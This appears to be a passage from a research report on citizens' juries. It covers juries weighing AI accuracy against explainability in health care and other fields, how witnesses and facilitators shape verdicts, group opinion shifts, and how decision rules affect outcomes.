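The disagreement looks smaller if we ask only whether jurors would give up some accuracy for some explanation. Twelve Manchester jurors and 15 Coventry jurors chose A or B, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.44). The juries differed mainly in how many people chose B, the middle system. Some may have thought a partial explanation was what an applicant needed, while others may have chosen B because they were unsure. We don't know how Coventry's 14 supporters of B would have voted if the ballot had offered only A and C.

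The combined figure of 20 votes out of 36 for system B does not show any of this. An organiser would have reported a clear winner after running only the Coventry jury, but not after running only the Manchester jury.

### Whether accuracy and explanation really conflict

In every vote, jurors had to accept the premise that better explanations make AI systems less accurate. The organisers chose the accuracy figures of 75%, 85% and 95% to give jurors clear and consistent choices, not to describe real systems. The ICO admits that some experts consider this trade-off artificial. It also says that the scenarios arguably overstated how accurate some systems are and left out how reliably they work when conditions change, which may have led jurors to put too much trust in accuracy.

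The size of the accuracy gap between the systems also matters. A juror who chose C over B for stroke accepted that a partial explanation was worth less than a tenth of the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If C had been only one point more accurate than B, the same choice would have required the explanation to be worth less than a hundredth of that harm. Some of the 31 jurors might then have switched to B, so a hospital whose two systems score 94% and 95% can learn little from their votes about which to use.

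Most people want an explanation if it doesn't make the AI less accurate. The research team cites a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, but nobody had told the physicians that such AI would be less accurate. It suggests that this omission may partly explain why physicians seemed to care more about explanations than the jurors did. Physicians also have to answer for their decisions, so the two groups might have disagreed even if they had answered the same question.

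Technical research doesn't support a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Complex models do better on some problems because they can capture patterns that simple ones miss. On others a simple model does about as well, so the hospital or employer can have both accuracy and an explanation. There are also methods that produce an explanation for a complex model after it has made a decision. Hunsicker and colleagues warn that these methods themselves need testing and may not reveal how the system works in general. They conclude that the strength of the conflict depends on the field and the resources available. People from industry told the ICO that organisations could usually explain their systems, and that the real obstacle was cost. A jury asked whether a company should spend more money on explanations might have given a very different answer from one asked to sacrifice correct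 diagnoses.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the juries' findings could have come out differently. McGrath reinterprets them in terms of ambivalence, in which a person holds conflicting attitudes to the same thing, and notes that other forms of explanation exist. The kidney votes support the ambivalence reading. Thirteen jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one. At least ten jurors therefore valued an explanation and still chose to go without it, which a count of votes for C does not show.

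Question wording may also have affected how ambivalent jurors appeared. Thirteen jurors called an explanation important for the kidney decision, but only four said it would matter "quite a lot" or "very much" if the NHS chose system C, the most accurate one, and gave almost no explanation. Naming that system in the second question may have reminded jurors of what they would gain. For the other three decisions, the totals from the two questions differed by no more than two votes.

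The jurors' reasons suggest that most had noticed the conflict and resolved it. In HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, one juror said that in a matter of life or death "it is not essential to provide an explanation." Others wrote that fixing the problem came first and that other kinds of explanation could follow. In the kidney scenario, they still expected a doctor to tell the patient about the decision and answer questions. The patient would then learn what the match meant for her, but not how the computer had found it.

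McGrath is right that jurors who voted for system C were not voting against explanations. But the evidence of ambivalence doesn't overturn the result, because jurors who wanted an explanation could have chosen B and very few did. The verdict is best read as conditional. If hospitals really had to accept ten more mistakes in every 100 decisions to get a partial explanation from the computer, these jurors would rather have the accuracy.

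Accuracy figures may be the wrong basis for some decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) connects explainability with procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made. A defendant can reasonably demand reasons even when the decision is correct. The jurors who gave up 20 points of accuracy for a full explanation in the criminal justice scenario may have had a similar concern.

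### Open questions about AI in health care

Other groups have discussed AI in health care without having to trade one value for another.

| Exercise | Participants | Question, in brief | Main conclusion on health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2018 | 29 | On what conditions, if any, are automated decisions appropriate? | AI would lack empathy |
| Coventry and Manchester, 2019 | 36 | Should AI explain itself if this makes it less accurate? | Accuracy matters more |
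| Australia, 2023 | 28 | When, if ever, should health systems use AI to detect or diagnose disease? | Use it under a national charter and an independent body |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 78 | What should the regulation of AI in health care prioritise? | Accuracy, with human oversight |

The RSA's 2018 jury considered the same three fields as the ICO's. Its members worried about a lack of explanation in recruitment and wanted human oversight in criminal justice, according to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*. These concerns fit the later votes and the suspicion that some support for system A was support for human involvement. In health care, however, the RSA's jurors were most concerned that AI would lack the emotional depth to treat a patient as a whole person, and the 2019 ballot had no option for jurors who valued empathy.

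*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Australian jury, whose quality Frost and colleagues later assessed. The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, then met for three days in Sydney. They wrote their own 15 recommendations, each of which needed the support of at least 24 of the 28 jurors, and 13 were unanimous. The jury wanted a national charter for AI in health care, independent decision-making, continuing evaluation and compulsory reporting of poor results. It also said that all Australians had a right to benefit from AI.

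Much of this unanimity probably comes from the question being open-ended. Nearly everyone can agree that benefits should outweigh harms, but the 2019 jurors had to say how many wrong diagnoses they would accept in exchange for an explanation. The published performance figures that the Australian jury demanded are also a different kind of openness from explanations. They would show the public how well a system works overall, even if it can't explain individual decisions.

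The charge left room for refusal by including "if any". The invitation left less room because it asked "How do we use artificial intelligence to check for diseases and who should decide?" This question, reproduced in *Supplementary methods and results* (Carter, Aquino and Carolan, 2024), takes the use of AI for granted, although the letter then described both benefits and serious dangers. The organisers sent the letter to 6,000 households and received 109 eligible replies, but they can't tell whether the wording affected who replied.

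Below the charge, the organisers listed four matters for jurors to consider, including what to do about bias and unfair outcomes. Fairness became one of the two most frequent concerns in the Australian jury's recommendations, whereas the English jurors had raised no worry about bias in the stroke scenario. The prompt may have contributed to this difference, but so may the Australian jury's session on bias and the different examples it studied. Carter and colleagues concede that other examples might have led to other judgements. The charge and examples covered only diagnosis and screening, but the recommendations covered AI throughout health care because the lead facilitator chose to support a more general approach.

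The jurors thought the issue was clearly defined, but Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire had no question about whether the charge was biased. Nearly a third of the jurors wanted more time. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and support for AI rose too. Only one jury was held, so it is unclear whether other people would have moved in the same direction.

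The Health Foundation, a British charity, published *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* in September 2026. The report combines a national poll with workshops that Ipsos, a research company, ran online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Accuracy was the participants' highest priority, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They also wanted human oversight, especially of diagnosis, and stricter rules for riskier uses.

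Participants in two British exercises seven years apart therefore stressed accuracy in health care, though they were asked quite different questions. That makes it less likely that the ICO's three options created the preference. But the 2026 standard would rule out only system A, which was worse than a human expert. System B matched a human expert and could provide partial explanations, so someone who held the 2026 participants' views could have chosen either B or C.

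The two groups also viewed speed differently. The 2019 jurors saw it as essential in diagnosing a stroke. The 2026 participants valued it for reducing waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. Both groups may have been right about the cases they had in mind, because there is usually time for a doctor to check the computer's answer for a patient on a waiting list, but there may not be for a patient having a stroke.

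## How witnesses are chosen and what difference it makes

The 2019 juries on AI heard from a patient waiting for a kidney but not from a rejected job applicant, and this may have affected their votes. Every jury faces the same problem, because jurors learn much of what they know about the subject from witnesses the organisers choose. The organisers of the two English pairs of juries on health data in 2016 documented these choices in unusual detail, publishing the witness lists, the programmes and many of the jurors' complaints.

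### Who testified in 2016

| Role | January pair (linked records) | November pair (eight uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | A family doctor; a manager from the data protection regulator | The programme's director of public engagement; a family doctor; a law lecturer |
| Ethical arguments on both sides | A bioethicist | The same bioethicist |
| Presenting the plans, or the case for using records | A researcher from a centre that co-sponsored the juries | The same researcher, now as the programme's director; a consultant on the programme's data controls; an executive on why companies want records |
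| For caution | A campaigner for medical confidentiality | A technology journalist, on commercial uses |
| Balancing | None | A doctor and barrister, on the planned uses; the same journalist, on commercial uses |

The Health eResearch Centre's (HeRC's) *Brief for expert witnesses* (2016) gave each of the two January advocates 20 minutes to make a strong case for one side and tell the jurors how to answer the charge. According to Tully and colleagues, Sam Smith of the campaign group medConfidential spoke about re-identification, misuse by companies and the use of data to close services. HeRC, one of the juries' two sponsors, acknowledged that both centres had a direct interest in using patient records, and it kept the people who commissioned the juries out of much of the design. However, John Ainsworth, who argued for sharing, was a HeRC researcher.

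Ainsworth returned in November as director of Connected Health Cities, the programme whose plans the jurors were judging. Three of the nine witnesses worked for the programme, including one of the impartial ones. Nobody had Smith's job of arguing against the four planned projects. Instead, on the jurors' behalf, the doctor and barrister Jon Fistein cross-examined Ainsworth, and the journalist Alexander Martin cross-examined the executive who explained the commercial uses.

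A cross-examiner can expose a weak claim but mostly has to respond to what the other witness chose to present. An advocate can raise a new argument, for example that the NHS should spend the money on staff. Leaving Ainsworth out would have been odd, since he knew the projects well and the jurors needed to question somebody who did. The problem was that no speaker had equal time to argue that a project shouldn't go ahead.

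However, the jurors didn't simply follow the director. Support for the frailty project in Manchester fell sharply, for example. Jurors had seen news about an underfunded health service, which no choice of witnesses could have prevented. An interested witness therefore doesn't guarantee approval, at least on a subject jurors already know something about.

Some people had more than one role. Ainsworth signed the foreword to the programme's official report on the juries. He and Mary Tully, the programme's director of public engagement, co-wrote the journal article about them. That article lists both as witnesses, but the only conflict of interest it declares is that of Malcolm Oswald, whose company ran the juries. The law lecturer, Mark Taylor, had sat on the oversight panel for the January pair. Ainsworth and the bioethicist, Søren Holm, testified in both pairs, so agreement between the January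 and November juries is less independent than it looks.

### What organisers ask witnesses to cover

HeRC gave each of January's impartial witnesses a list of questions to answer. The family doctor, Ralph Sullivan, had to explain what would happen to the NHS and its patients if records weren't available for research and planning. Neither impartial witness had to explain what would happen to patients if the records leaked. Smith could talk about leaks, but the jurors knew he was there to argue for one side. They may have discounted his account of the harms more than Sullivan's account of the benefits, even if both were accurate.

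HeRC also told the advocates to avoid claims based on uncertain or disputed facts. This is a sensible protection against scare stories, but it is probably harder on the side that warns about risks, because researchers can cite completed studies while campaigners can say little about a danger that nobody has measured. For example, nobody knows how likely re-identification from doctors' free-text notes is, because so few have ever been shared. Ford and colleagues found that witnesses in the Brighton jury on these notes couldn't always answer jurors' questions about privacy.

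All five January witnesses were also told that two points were common ground: using records for everybody's benefit is good, and confidentiality deserves protection. HeRC openly described these as value judgements. They are hard to dispute, but they defined the task as a balance between two aims, so a witness who thought a third aim mattered more would have had to depart from the brief to say so.

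Impartial experts are hard to find because most people who understand how computers extract information from doctors' notes learned it by doing that work. The Brighton jury had five impartial witnesses, plus a researcher who argued for sharing free text and a campaigner who argued for caution. Ford and colleagues admit that the experts came from text analysis and so were more likely to favour using medical data. The organisers added a balancing witness to challenge two of these experts, and let jurors question one of the two again after they had had a day to discuss her talk.

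Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, argue that no expert is neutral. In 2019 they ran a one-day jury with 12 people on what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Kennedy and Jones were the only expert witnesses, and Steedman facilitated. The three defend this arrangement partly by saying that any other experts would have shaped the discussion too. That is true, but other experts might have shaped it differently, and jurors will find it harder to question the organisers' view of a subject if the organisers are their only source of expertise. Usefully, the jurors drafted their criteria for trust before the first expert spoke and again afterwards, so the two drafts show what changed around a single talk.

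### The order of the evidence

Organisers usually start with how a system works. The January programme opened with what patient records contain and how the NHS uses them. *Expert witness presentation and guiding question*, an appendix from an Australian project on family doctors' records, begins the same way, with talks on what the records contain, who uses them, how researchers link them and an existing scheme for sharing them. Jurors would struggle to follow an objection to data linkage without knowing what linkage is. But this order also means they hear about many uses of the data before anyone questions those uses.

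In January the last speaker before the first votes was Holm, whose job was to give ethical arguments on both sides. Sarah Clement of the Information Commissioner's Office, who sat on the oversight panel, noted beforehand that his talk ended by arguing that consent was unnecessary if regulation was strong enough. Only a minority of each jury then voted against giving patients a choice, which suggests that the last talk did not decide the vote.

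One York juror complained about the order of topics in November. The jurors discussed the programme's own projects on the second day and the commercial uses on the third, when, the juror wrote, "most people were tired". The juror thought people questioned the commercial uses less than they would have at the start, and suspected that the organisers were really interested in those uses.

The votes are only weak evidence for this complaint. Support for the drug company and the sepsis software rose, as it would if tired jurors had stopped objecting, but support for the fitness app and the health club, which jurors considered on the same day, fell almost to nothing. Tiredness might still have raised support for the two uses with a plausible medical benefit. The organisers could have looked for such an effect by reversing the order of the two days in York, but a single reversed jury would not have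 been conclusive because the jurors and the region were different too.

### What jurors said about bias

At the end of each 2016 jury, the organisers asked whether the impartial witnesses had ever tried to influence jurors towards particular conclusions.

| Jury | Not at all | At least occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester, January, jury 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Manchester, January, jury 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Manchester, November | 15 | 3 |
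| York, November | 16 | 2 |

Four fifths of the jurors saw no attempt to influence them. Jury 1 was the most critical, although both January juries heard the same two people give the same talks. A gap that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Jurors who did see bias could disagree about its direction. Clement reports that one member of jury 1 wrote that Sullivan was positive about sharing data, while another wrote that he "advocated privacy".

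Most other complaints were about a bias towards sharing. Clement recorded a comment in jury 2 that the witness in favour was much stronger than the one against. One juror thought such differences in quality were a deliberate attempt to manipulate the proceedings. One person from each January jury objected to the worksheets for the third day, which set out the case for giving organisations access more fully than the case against. In Brighton, 15 of the 18 jurors thought the information was balanced, three thought it favoured using the data, and none thought it favoured privacy.

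Connected Health Cities similarly reported that three York jurors saw the witnesses on the second and third days as tilted towards sharing. The journal article, however, shows only two York jurors reporting influence by someone other than the facilitators or impartial witnesses. The numbers are small either way, but nearly all the complaints whose direction is known were about a tilt towards sharing.

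On HeRC's daily feedback forms (2016), 13 of the 18 people who attended the first day of jury 1 gave neutrality the top score of five, four gave it a four and one gave it a one. One comment asked for slightly more time to question the experts.

These questionnaires aren't very sensitive, as the Brighton jury's answers show. Twelve of its 18 members said that nobody except the facilitators and their fellow jurors had tried to influence them at all, although two witnesses had openly tried to because it was their job. Ford and colleagues suggest that the question should have excluded those two witnesses, and that jurors may have given the answer they thought was expected. Some probably took "influence" to mean improper influence. A member of the second January jury gave Smith's name in answer and added, "that is what he was supposed to do." If a question misses most of the persuasion that everyone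 knows took place, low scores are weak evidence about persuasion that nobody announced.

Another problem is that HeRC asked whether witnesses had *tried* to influence the jurors, which is a question about motives. A witness who speaks honestly and tries to persuade nobody can still leave out a fact that would have changed several votes.

Jurors can't report that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. They noticed the slant in the worksheets because it was visible in the wording. One juror pointed out that the arguments for access were written as statements and those against as questions. If the worksheets had left out an objection altogether, jurors would have had no wording to compare. The Brighton programme didn't cover linking the notes to other records or letting companies use them, and a juror who had never thought of either could truthfully have called the information balanced.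 Ford and colleagues accept that the talks may have missed points that would have influenced the decision.

A juror can also feel fairly treated and still lack information. According to Oswald's presentation about the project, one member of the second January jury disagreed with some of the findings but supported the process "100%". That is good evidence that jurors could comfortably disagree, but it can't show whether the five witnesses had told them everything that mattered. People who already know the subject, including people who oppose the plans, would need to judge that.

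### Separating information from discussion

Witnesses matter more if jurors change their minds while listening to them than if they do so in later discussion. The published votes from the 2016 juries don't show which happened, because they were taken mainly at the beginning and the end. In York, for example, 11 jurors changed their answer on the sepsis software, ten of them towards approval. If the changes were random and independent, a split that uneven would happen only about one time in 85. But between the two answers the jurors heard every witness, watched a video about the software, heard a cross-examination and talked for days.

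The organisers of the Scottish jury on newborn blood spots asked jurors about their concerns after each day. Concern rose only slightly after the more critical witnesses had spoken, and the jurors' own discussion could have caused that rise.

In a 2003 study of a citizens' jury, Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes changed most before the formal deliberation. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), call the study careful but point out that it had no control group. People may change their minds when they first concentrate on a subject, whoever is speaking, and early changes may be larger because jurors start with weaker opinions. The finding still suggests that organisers should worry at least as much about the evidence as about pressure in the discussion.

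Minozzi and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the two. In 2017 they recruited several hundred constituents of two American senators to consider immigration reform, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched short videos about the policy options and discussed them online with people from the same state. Another watched the same videos alone and completed a questionnaire about the same trade-offs. The third could use the same material or skip it.

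Thinking through the material alone had clear benefits over just having access to it, and the overall effect of group discussion was almost twice as large. But the researchers measured benefits such as satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and whether people felt they had changed their minds. They didn't test whether discussion changed which policy people preferred, so their result doesn't contradict Goodin and Niemeyer's. Discussion could teach people more and leave them more satisfied even if the evidence had changed their opinions most. All three groups also had access to the same videos, so the experiment can't show what effect different speakers would have had.

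An experiment on witnesses could use individuals instead of juries. Researchers could record the talks, randomly decide who sees the campaigner's, and then ask everyone the jury's question. Because participants would not influence one another, about 94 in each group would be enough to detect a shift from 40% to 60%. The experiment would show how much one talk matters before discussion, but not whether three days with other jurors would weaken or strengthen that effect.

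### How well the safeguards work

Oversight panels are the standard protection against bias. For the January pair, HeRC's *Brief for oversight panel* (2016) provided for two reviews, each covering no more than 20 pages and followed by a two-hour conference call. The panel got the organisers to change some of the materials, and the Brighton panel requested changes to several witnesses' slides. However, nobody has run the same jury with and without a panel to find out whether it changes the verdict.

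The January panel's statements show its value and its limits. Clement signed HeRC's *Oversight panel bias questionnaire* (2016) three days before the first jury met, and was only "partially satisfied" that the design had minimised bias. She wrote that more of the material assumed that the linked records were useful, necessary and legal, which might make it hard for jurors to consider refusing them. She also thought that the advocate against sharing took a stronger position than the one in favour, which could either convince jurors or put them off. The juror who later found the witness in favour "much stronger" was presumably judging how well the witness spoke, which reviewers can't know from a draft.

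Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics thought that critics of wider data use might be at an "argumentative disadvantage". He didn't count this as bias, because it probably reflected the wider public debate. That is a reasonable defence if the critics have weaker arguments. But if the disadvantage comes from having less money or fewer experts, a jury that reproduces it fails to correct a fault of ordinary debate.

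It is also unclear what the panel reviewed. HeRC says it did not review the two advocates' slides, since bias was to be expected in them, but Clement commented on the balance between the two arguments. The panel did review the worksheets, and Clement thought changes to them had largely fixed the problem, but a juror in each jury still found them slanted.

Panel members may share a point of view even if they have no stake in the verdict. The Brighton panel consisted of the head of data sharing and privacy at NHS England, the head of the National Data Guardian's office and the director of public engagement at Connected Health Cities. All three worked for bodies that use health data or advise on its use. Clement later analysed the January jurors' questionnaires and co-wrote the published study. A panel that included a critic from outside the field would be more likely to notice a missing objection.

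Opposed advocates are a more direct remedy, because each has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. The evidence for them is indirect and comes from the small-group experiments on framing, in which an opposing frame weakened the effect of the first one. Advocates also vary in skill. ClimateXChange (2023), a Scottish climate research centre, advises organisers not to manage witnesses' communication styles, and expects discussion and good facilitation to help participants see past them. The complaint in the second January jury suggests participants don't always do so. If each side has only one speaker, a weak performance can lose that side votes in both juries of a pair.

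Three Scottish juries on wind farms in 2013 and 2014 reduced this risk by having two speakers for each side and one neutral witness. The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses, several of whom couldn't attend all three juries. One of the seven was a member of the project's own board because nobody else was available. The final list of witnesses may therefore depend as much on who is available as on what the organisers consider balanced.

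Jurors could also choose witnesses themselves. This takes some power away from the organisers, but people who are new to a subject don't know who they need to hear from, and may pick speakers who agree with them. In longer juries, members can hear an initial set of witnesses and then choose others from a list. One project on nuclear power drew up its list from people who had contributed to a public inquiry, so it could include critics the organisers wouldn't have thought of. There is no good evidence yet on whether juries that choose their witnesses reach different verdicts.

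Repeated juries usually hear the same witnesses. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens' Juries*, for example, planned this for all three of its juries in 2021. Organisers who are already paying for a pair of juries could replace one advocate with another from the same side for the second jury. A single pair would show very little, but about 15 pairs from several projects that published their votes would be enough to detect a 20-point effect at an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

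## How facilitators and group discussion move opinions

Repeated juries usually share a facilitator as well as witnesses. Kyle Bozentko led all four 2016 juries on health data. If his way of running a discussion favoured one answer, it could have done so every time, and the two juries in each pair would still have agreed. Facilitators should keep their own views on the charge to themselves, but they spend more time with the jurors than any witness does and handle nearly everything the jury writes.

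### From the first remark to the final report

Even a neutral facilitator can influence which arguments a jury hears, because the facilitator decides who speaks next. If the discussion runs freely, confident people will speak most. Going round the table also brings in people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

Facilitators also turn remarks into short notes. If a juror says she would share her records with a company she trusted, the facilitator could write "support with safeguards" or "distrust of companies". Either is a fair summary, but an official would draw different conclusions from each.

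Merging similar points can change which reason ranks first. With three votes per juror, as in 2016, a jury of 18 has 54 votes to spread over its list of reasons. Suppose lack of funding ranks first with 17 votes, while leaks by hackers get 13, snooping by staff 12 and everything else 12. If the facilitator had combined hackers and staff under "security", that reason could have had up to 25 votes.

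A facilitator can also affect which questions get a vote. In Parramatta, the facilitator settled the question of consent by asking whether everyone agreed, so anyone with doubts would have had to openly disagree with the rest of the group.

The report comes last. Jurors who edit the draft together on a screen, as the Manchester jurors did, should catch any plain mistake. They are less likely to correct the emphasis, because the discussion starts from the facilitator's draft and tired jurors will probably accept a sentence that is good enough.

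### Moderators who took sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when a moderator openly favours one option. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale University met in 24 groups of four to six to discuss two decisions about their own coursework. The first was whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. The second was whether to take a single final exam or a midterm followed by a smaller final. The students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, discussed each decision for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot. The majority's choice was binding on the whole class.

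Graduate students moderated the groups. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned each moderator to stay neutral or to back one of the options. Moderators who took sides read out three short scripted statements, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote, and could nod or shake their heads while the students talked. These moderators said afterwards that the script had made them feel paralysed.

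Even so, moderators who took a side changed many votes. Support for the long paper was 17% with a neutral moderator and 20.5 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for it. Support for the midterm was 94% with a neutral moderator and 19.8 points lower when the moderator argued for the single final exam, though some of the students who abandoned the midterm may have said they were indifferent rather than chosen the final. Arguing for the more popular option had smaller effects, of 14 and six points, but few students were left to win over. In a jury of 18, a 20-point shift is between three and four votes, enough to reverse a close result.

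The evidence is a little weaker than it appears in the paper, because Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent even though each moderator spoke to a whole group and its members influenced one another. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the true standard errors would be about 16% larger than the published ones, and both main effects would still be significant. With a correlation of 0.2, both effects would be borderline.

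Some of the students may also have had good reasons to switch. One scripted statement was that they could use the short paper as a draft of the long one, which is a sensible argument whoever makes it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing the moderator endorse them.

The researchers also randomly assigned some groups a rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. In the first decision, the rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, almost as much as the moderators' advocacy did. In the second, it reduced support for the popular option by eight points, which could easily be chance. This result matters more for juries than the advocacy does, because a neutral facilitator might routinely go round the table. If the effect is real, two impartial facilitators with different habits could get different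 verdicts from the same people.

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examined a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African country expecting oil revenue. The organisers randomly selected civil society leaders and public officials to moderate the meetings, and some of them ran more than one group. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in the outcomes, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences.

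The figure of a third may partly reflect chance, because a moderator who runs only two or three groups will seem influential if those groups happen to agree. The researchers also recorded the moderators' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups could have influenced the moderators. Spada and Vreeland consider that unlikely because it would require moderators who were both very persuasive and very easily persuaded.

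Neither study closely resembles a citizens' jury. The São Tomé moderators were public figures who may have cared about the result. At Yale, the moderator was the only outsider the students heard from, whereas jurors hear from several witnesses and have days to notice if a facilitator is pushing them. A trained facilitator who gives no opinion on the charge should therefore directly shift jurors' views by much less than 20 points. But the Yale moderators didn't summarise the discussion or write a report, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of those parts of a facilitator's job.

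### Trained facilitators in Tanzania

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, tried to avoid the problem found in São Tomé when they ran a deliberative poll on what Tanzania should do with its newly discovered natural gas. They randomly assigned 383 participants to groups of about 15. Trained and supervised facilitators encouraged people to speak, gave no opinions and did not seek agreement. Participants later answered a questionnaire individually.

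The facilitators' views had almost no measurable effect. The researchers measured opinions in standard deviations of the public's initial views. When a facilitator was one standard deviation more favourable to a policy, participants' later answers were 0.023 standard deviations more favourable, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.07. This range rules out an influence close to the one reported from São Tomé, at least through persuasion.

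Humphreys and colleagues had described two other routes. Participants might hide opinions that they expect the facilitator to dislike, or the facilitator might misreport what the group said. Sandefur and colleagues checked both by asking facilitators and independent note-takers to describe each group's discussion, and concluded that neither problem had occurred. But in their published figures, one set of descriptions leaned significantly away from the facilitator's own view, and it is unclear from the labels whether facilitators or note-takers wrote them. The writers may have overcorrected while trying to be fair, but the result could also be due to chance.

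The Tanzanian facilitators' reports had no effect on the main results, which came directly from the participants' questionnaires, but a jury's report goes through the facilitator. Organisers can add a similar safeguard by publishing the jurors' private votes next to the report, as the organisers of the 2016 juries did, so that readers can check the report against the votes. Readers can't tell from the votes whether the report gives the jurors' reasons fairly. To check that, organisers could ask a second facilitator to draft a report from the same notes and let the jurors compare the two.

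### Whether groups drift, and in which direction

Jurors also influence one another, whatever the facilitator does. Critics of deliberation expect three kinds of distortion: members' opinions become more alike, the group moves towards an extreme, or it adopts the views of its more privileged members. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for all three in 21 deliberative polls. Their data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

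They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure polarisation, they compared a group's average opinion before discussion (A₁) with its average afterwards (A₂):

P = (A₂ − A₁) × S

S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. P is therefore positive when the group moves towards the extreme it started nearer to. The measure of domination works the same way, except that S depends on whether the men, or the better educated or richer members, started above or below the group's average.

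| What might happen | How often it happened | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions become more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation falls by 0.013 |
| The group moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| The group moves towards its advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

*Group and issue combinations, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative size means movement in the opposite direction.*

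All of these effects are tiny, and two of the three distortions happened less than half the time. The effects are tiny even though people changed their minds. Group averages moved by 0.09 on a typical issue, but not consistently toward or away from the nearer extreme or the privileged members' views.

The averages suggest that these distortions are not routine, but they can't rule them out in any single group. If a retired nurse persuaded her whole group, this would count as domination only if her view matched that of the men, the graduates or the better off. Movement towards an extreme is also not always a fault. The York jury polarised by this measure when it came to support the sepsis software, but its members may simply have learned what the software was for.

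Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used random assignment to test whether the other people at a table influence a participant's opinions. In June 2010, nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities spent a day discussing how to reduce the national debt. The organisers shuffled the seating cards, so whether a participant sat with mostly liberal or mostly conservative people was random. The study covers 2,793 participants, who sat at 339 tables of typically about ten people and gave their opinions on six policies before and after the discussion.

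People's views moved towards those of the others at their table. Moderates, for example, became more conservative when seated with conservatives and more liberal when seated with liberals. Liberals and conservatives responded to their tables to about the same extent. Conservatives at conservative tables did not move especially far to the right, as we would expect them to if groups tended to polarise. Esterling and colleagues found the same pattern at a similar event on health care in California in 2007.

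Opinions on particular policies also shifted together at each table, even after the researchers allowed for political leanings. The researchers take this as evidence that people responded to arguments that weren't clearly left-wing or right-wing. But each table also had its own moderator, and differences in how the moderators ran the discussion could have produced some of this clustering, even though they were trained and told to stay out of the debate. Those differences can't explain the main result as easily, because it depends on which participants were randomly assigned to each table.

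The two American and international studies are consistent with each other if groups do shift their members' opinions, but in a direction that depends on who is in the group and what arguments they make. Discussion therefore won't necessarily bring a jury back to the public's average when chance has skewed its membership. If a jury of 18 happens to include a few more privacy-minded people than usual, they may persuade some of the others.

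The Tanzanian poll found no such effect from fellow participants, but it measured this much less precisely than the effect of facilitators. The confidence intervals extended about 0.4 on either side of the estimates, so if other members' average opinion was one unit higher, a participant might have moved by a third of a unit without the researchers detecting it.

### What the decision rule changes

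The same opinions can produce different verdicts depending on how many jurors have to agree. Suppose a jury of 18 votes once on a recommendation, and each juror decides independently.

| Support among the informed public | Passes by majority (10 votes) | Passes with 15 votes | Passes unanimously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 3% | Almost never |
| 80% | Over 99% | 50% | 2% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 99% | 40% |

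*Chance that a random jury of 18 adopts the recommendation.*

The Australian jury on AI required 24 of 28 votes to adopt a recommendation. If 80% of the informed public backed a proposal, a jury like that would adopt it only about 31% of the time, so a missing recommendation is not evidence that most people opposed it.

Juries can usually change the text they vote on. When they need broad agreement, they rewrite a proposal until enough jurors accept it. A juror who rejects "companies may use the records" might accept "companies may use the records where there is a clear public benefit", and supporters of the first version lose little by adding the condition. Everyone can then sign the recommendation, but a minister could interpret it in several ways. A majority vote on the first version would have divided the jury more but produced a recommendation that was easier to apply.

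The way organisers count votes also matters. On coded data, eight Brighton jurors favoured giving patients no choice, eight favoured an opt-out and two favoured an opt-in, so counting first choices gave a tie between the first two options. But if the jurors are ordered from least to most patient control, the middle two both chose the opt-out. The opt-out would also beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote if jurors preferred the option closest to their own.

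A group's decision rule can affect the discussion before anyone votes. In a 2012 experiment that Spada and Vreeland cite, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker found that women had less voice than men in group discussions. The gap closed when there were many women, or when there were few but the group had to decide unanimously. Under unanimity any member can block the decision, so a majority can't ignore the others as it could under majority rule.

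*Deliberation and Polarization* describes a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, sometimes in like-minded groups and sometimes in mixed ones. Some groups had to agree unanimously, while others used the median, or middle, of the amounts members proposed. Discussion led to fairer, more moderate divisions under both rules. Selfish members of mixed groups gave up the most, while generous members kept slightly more than before.

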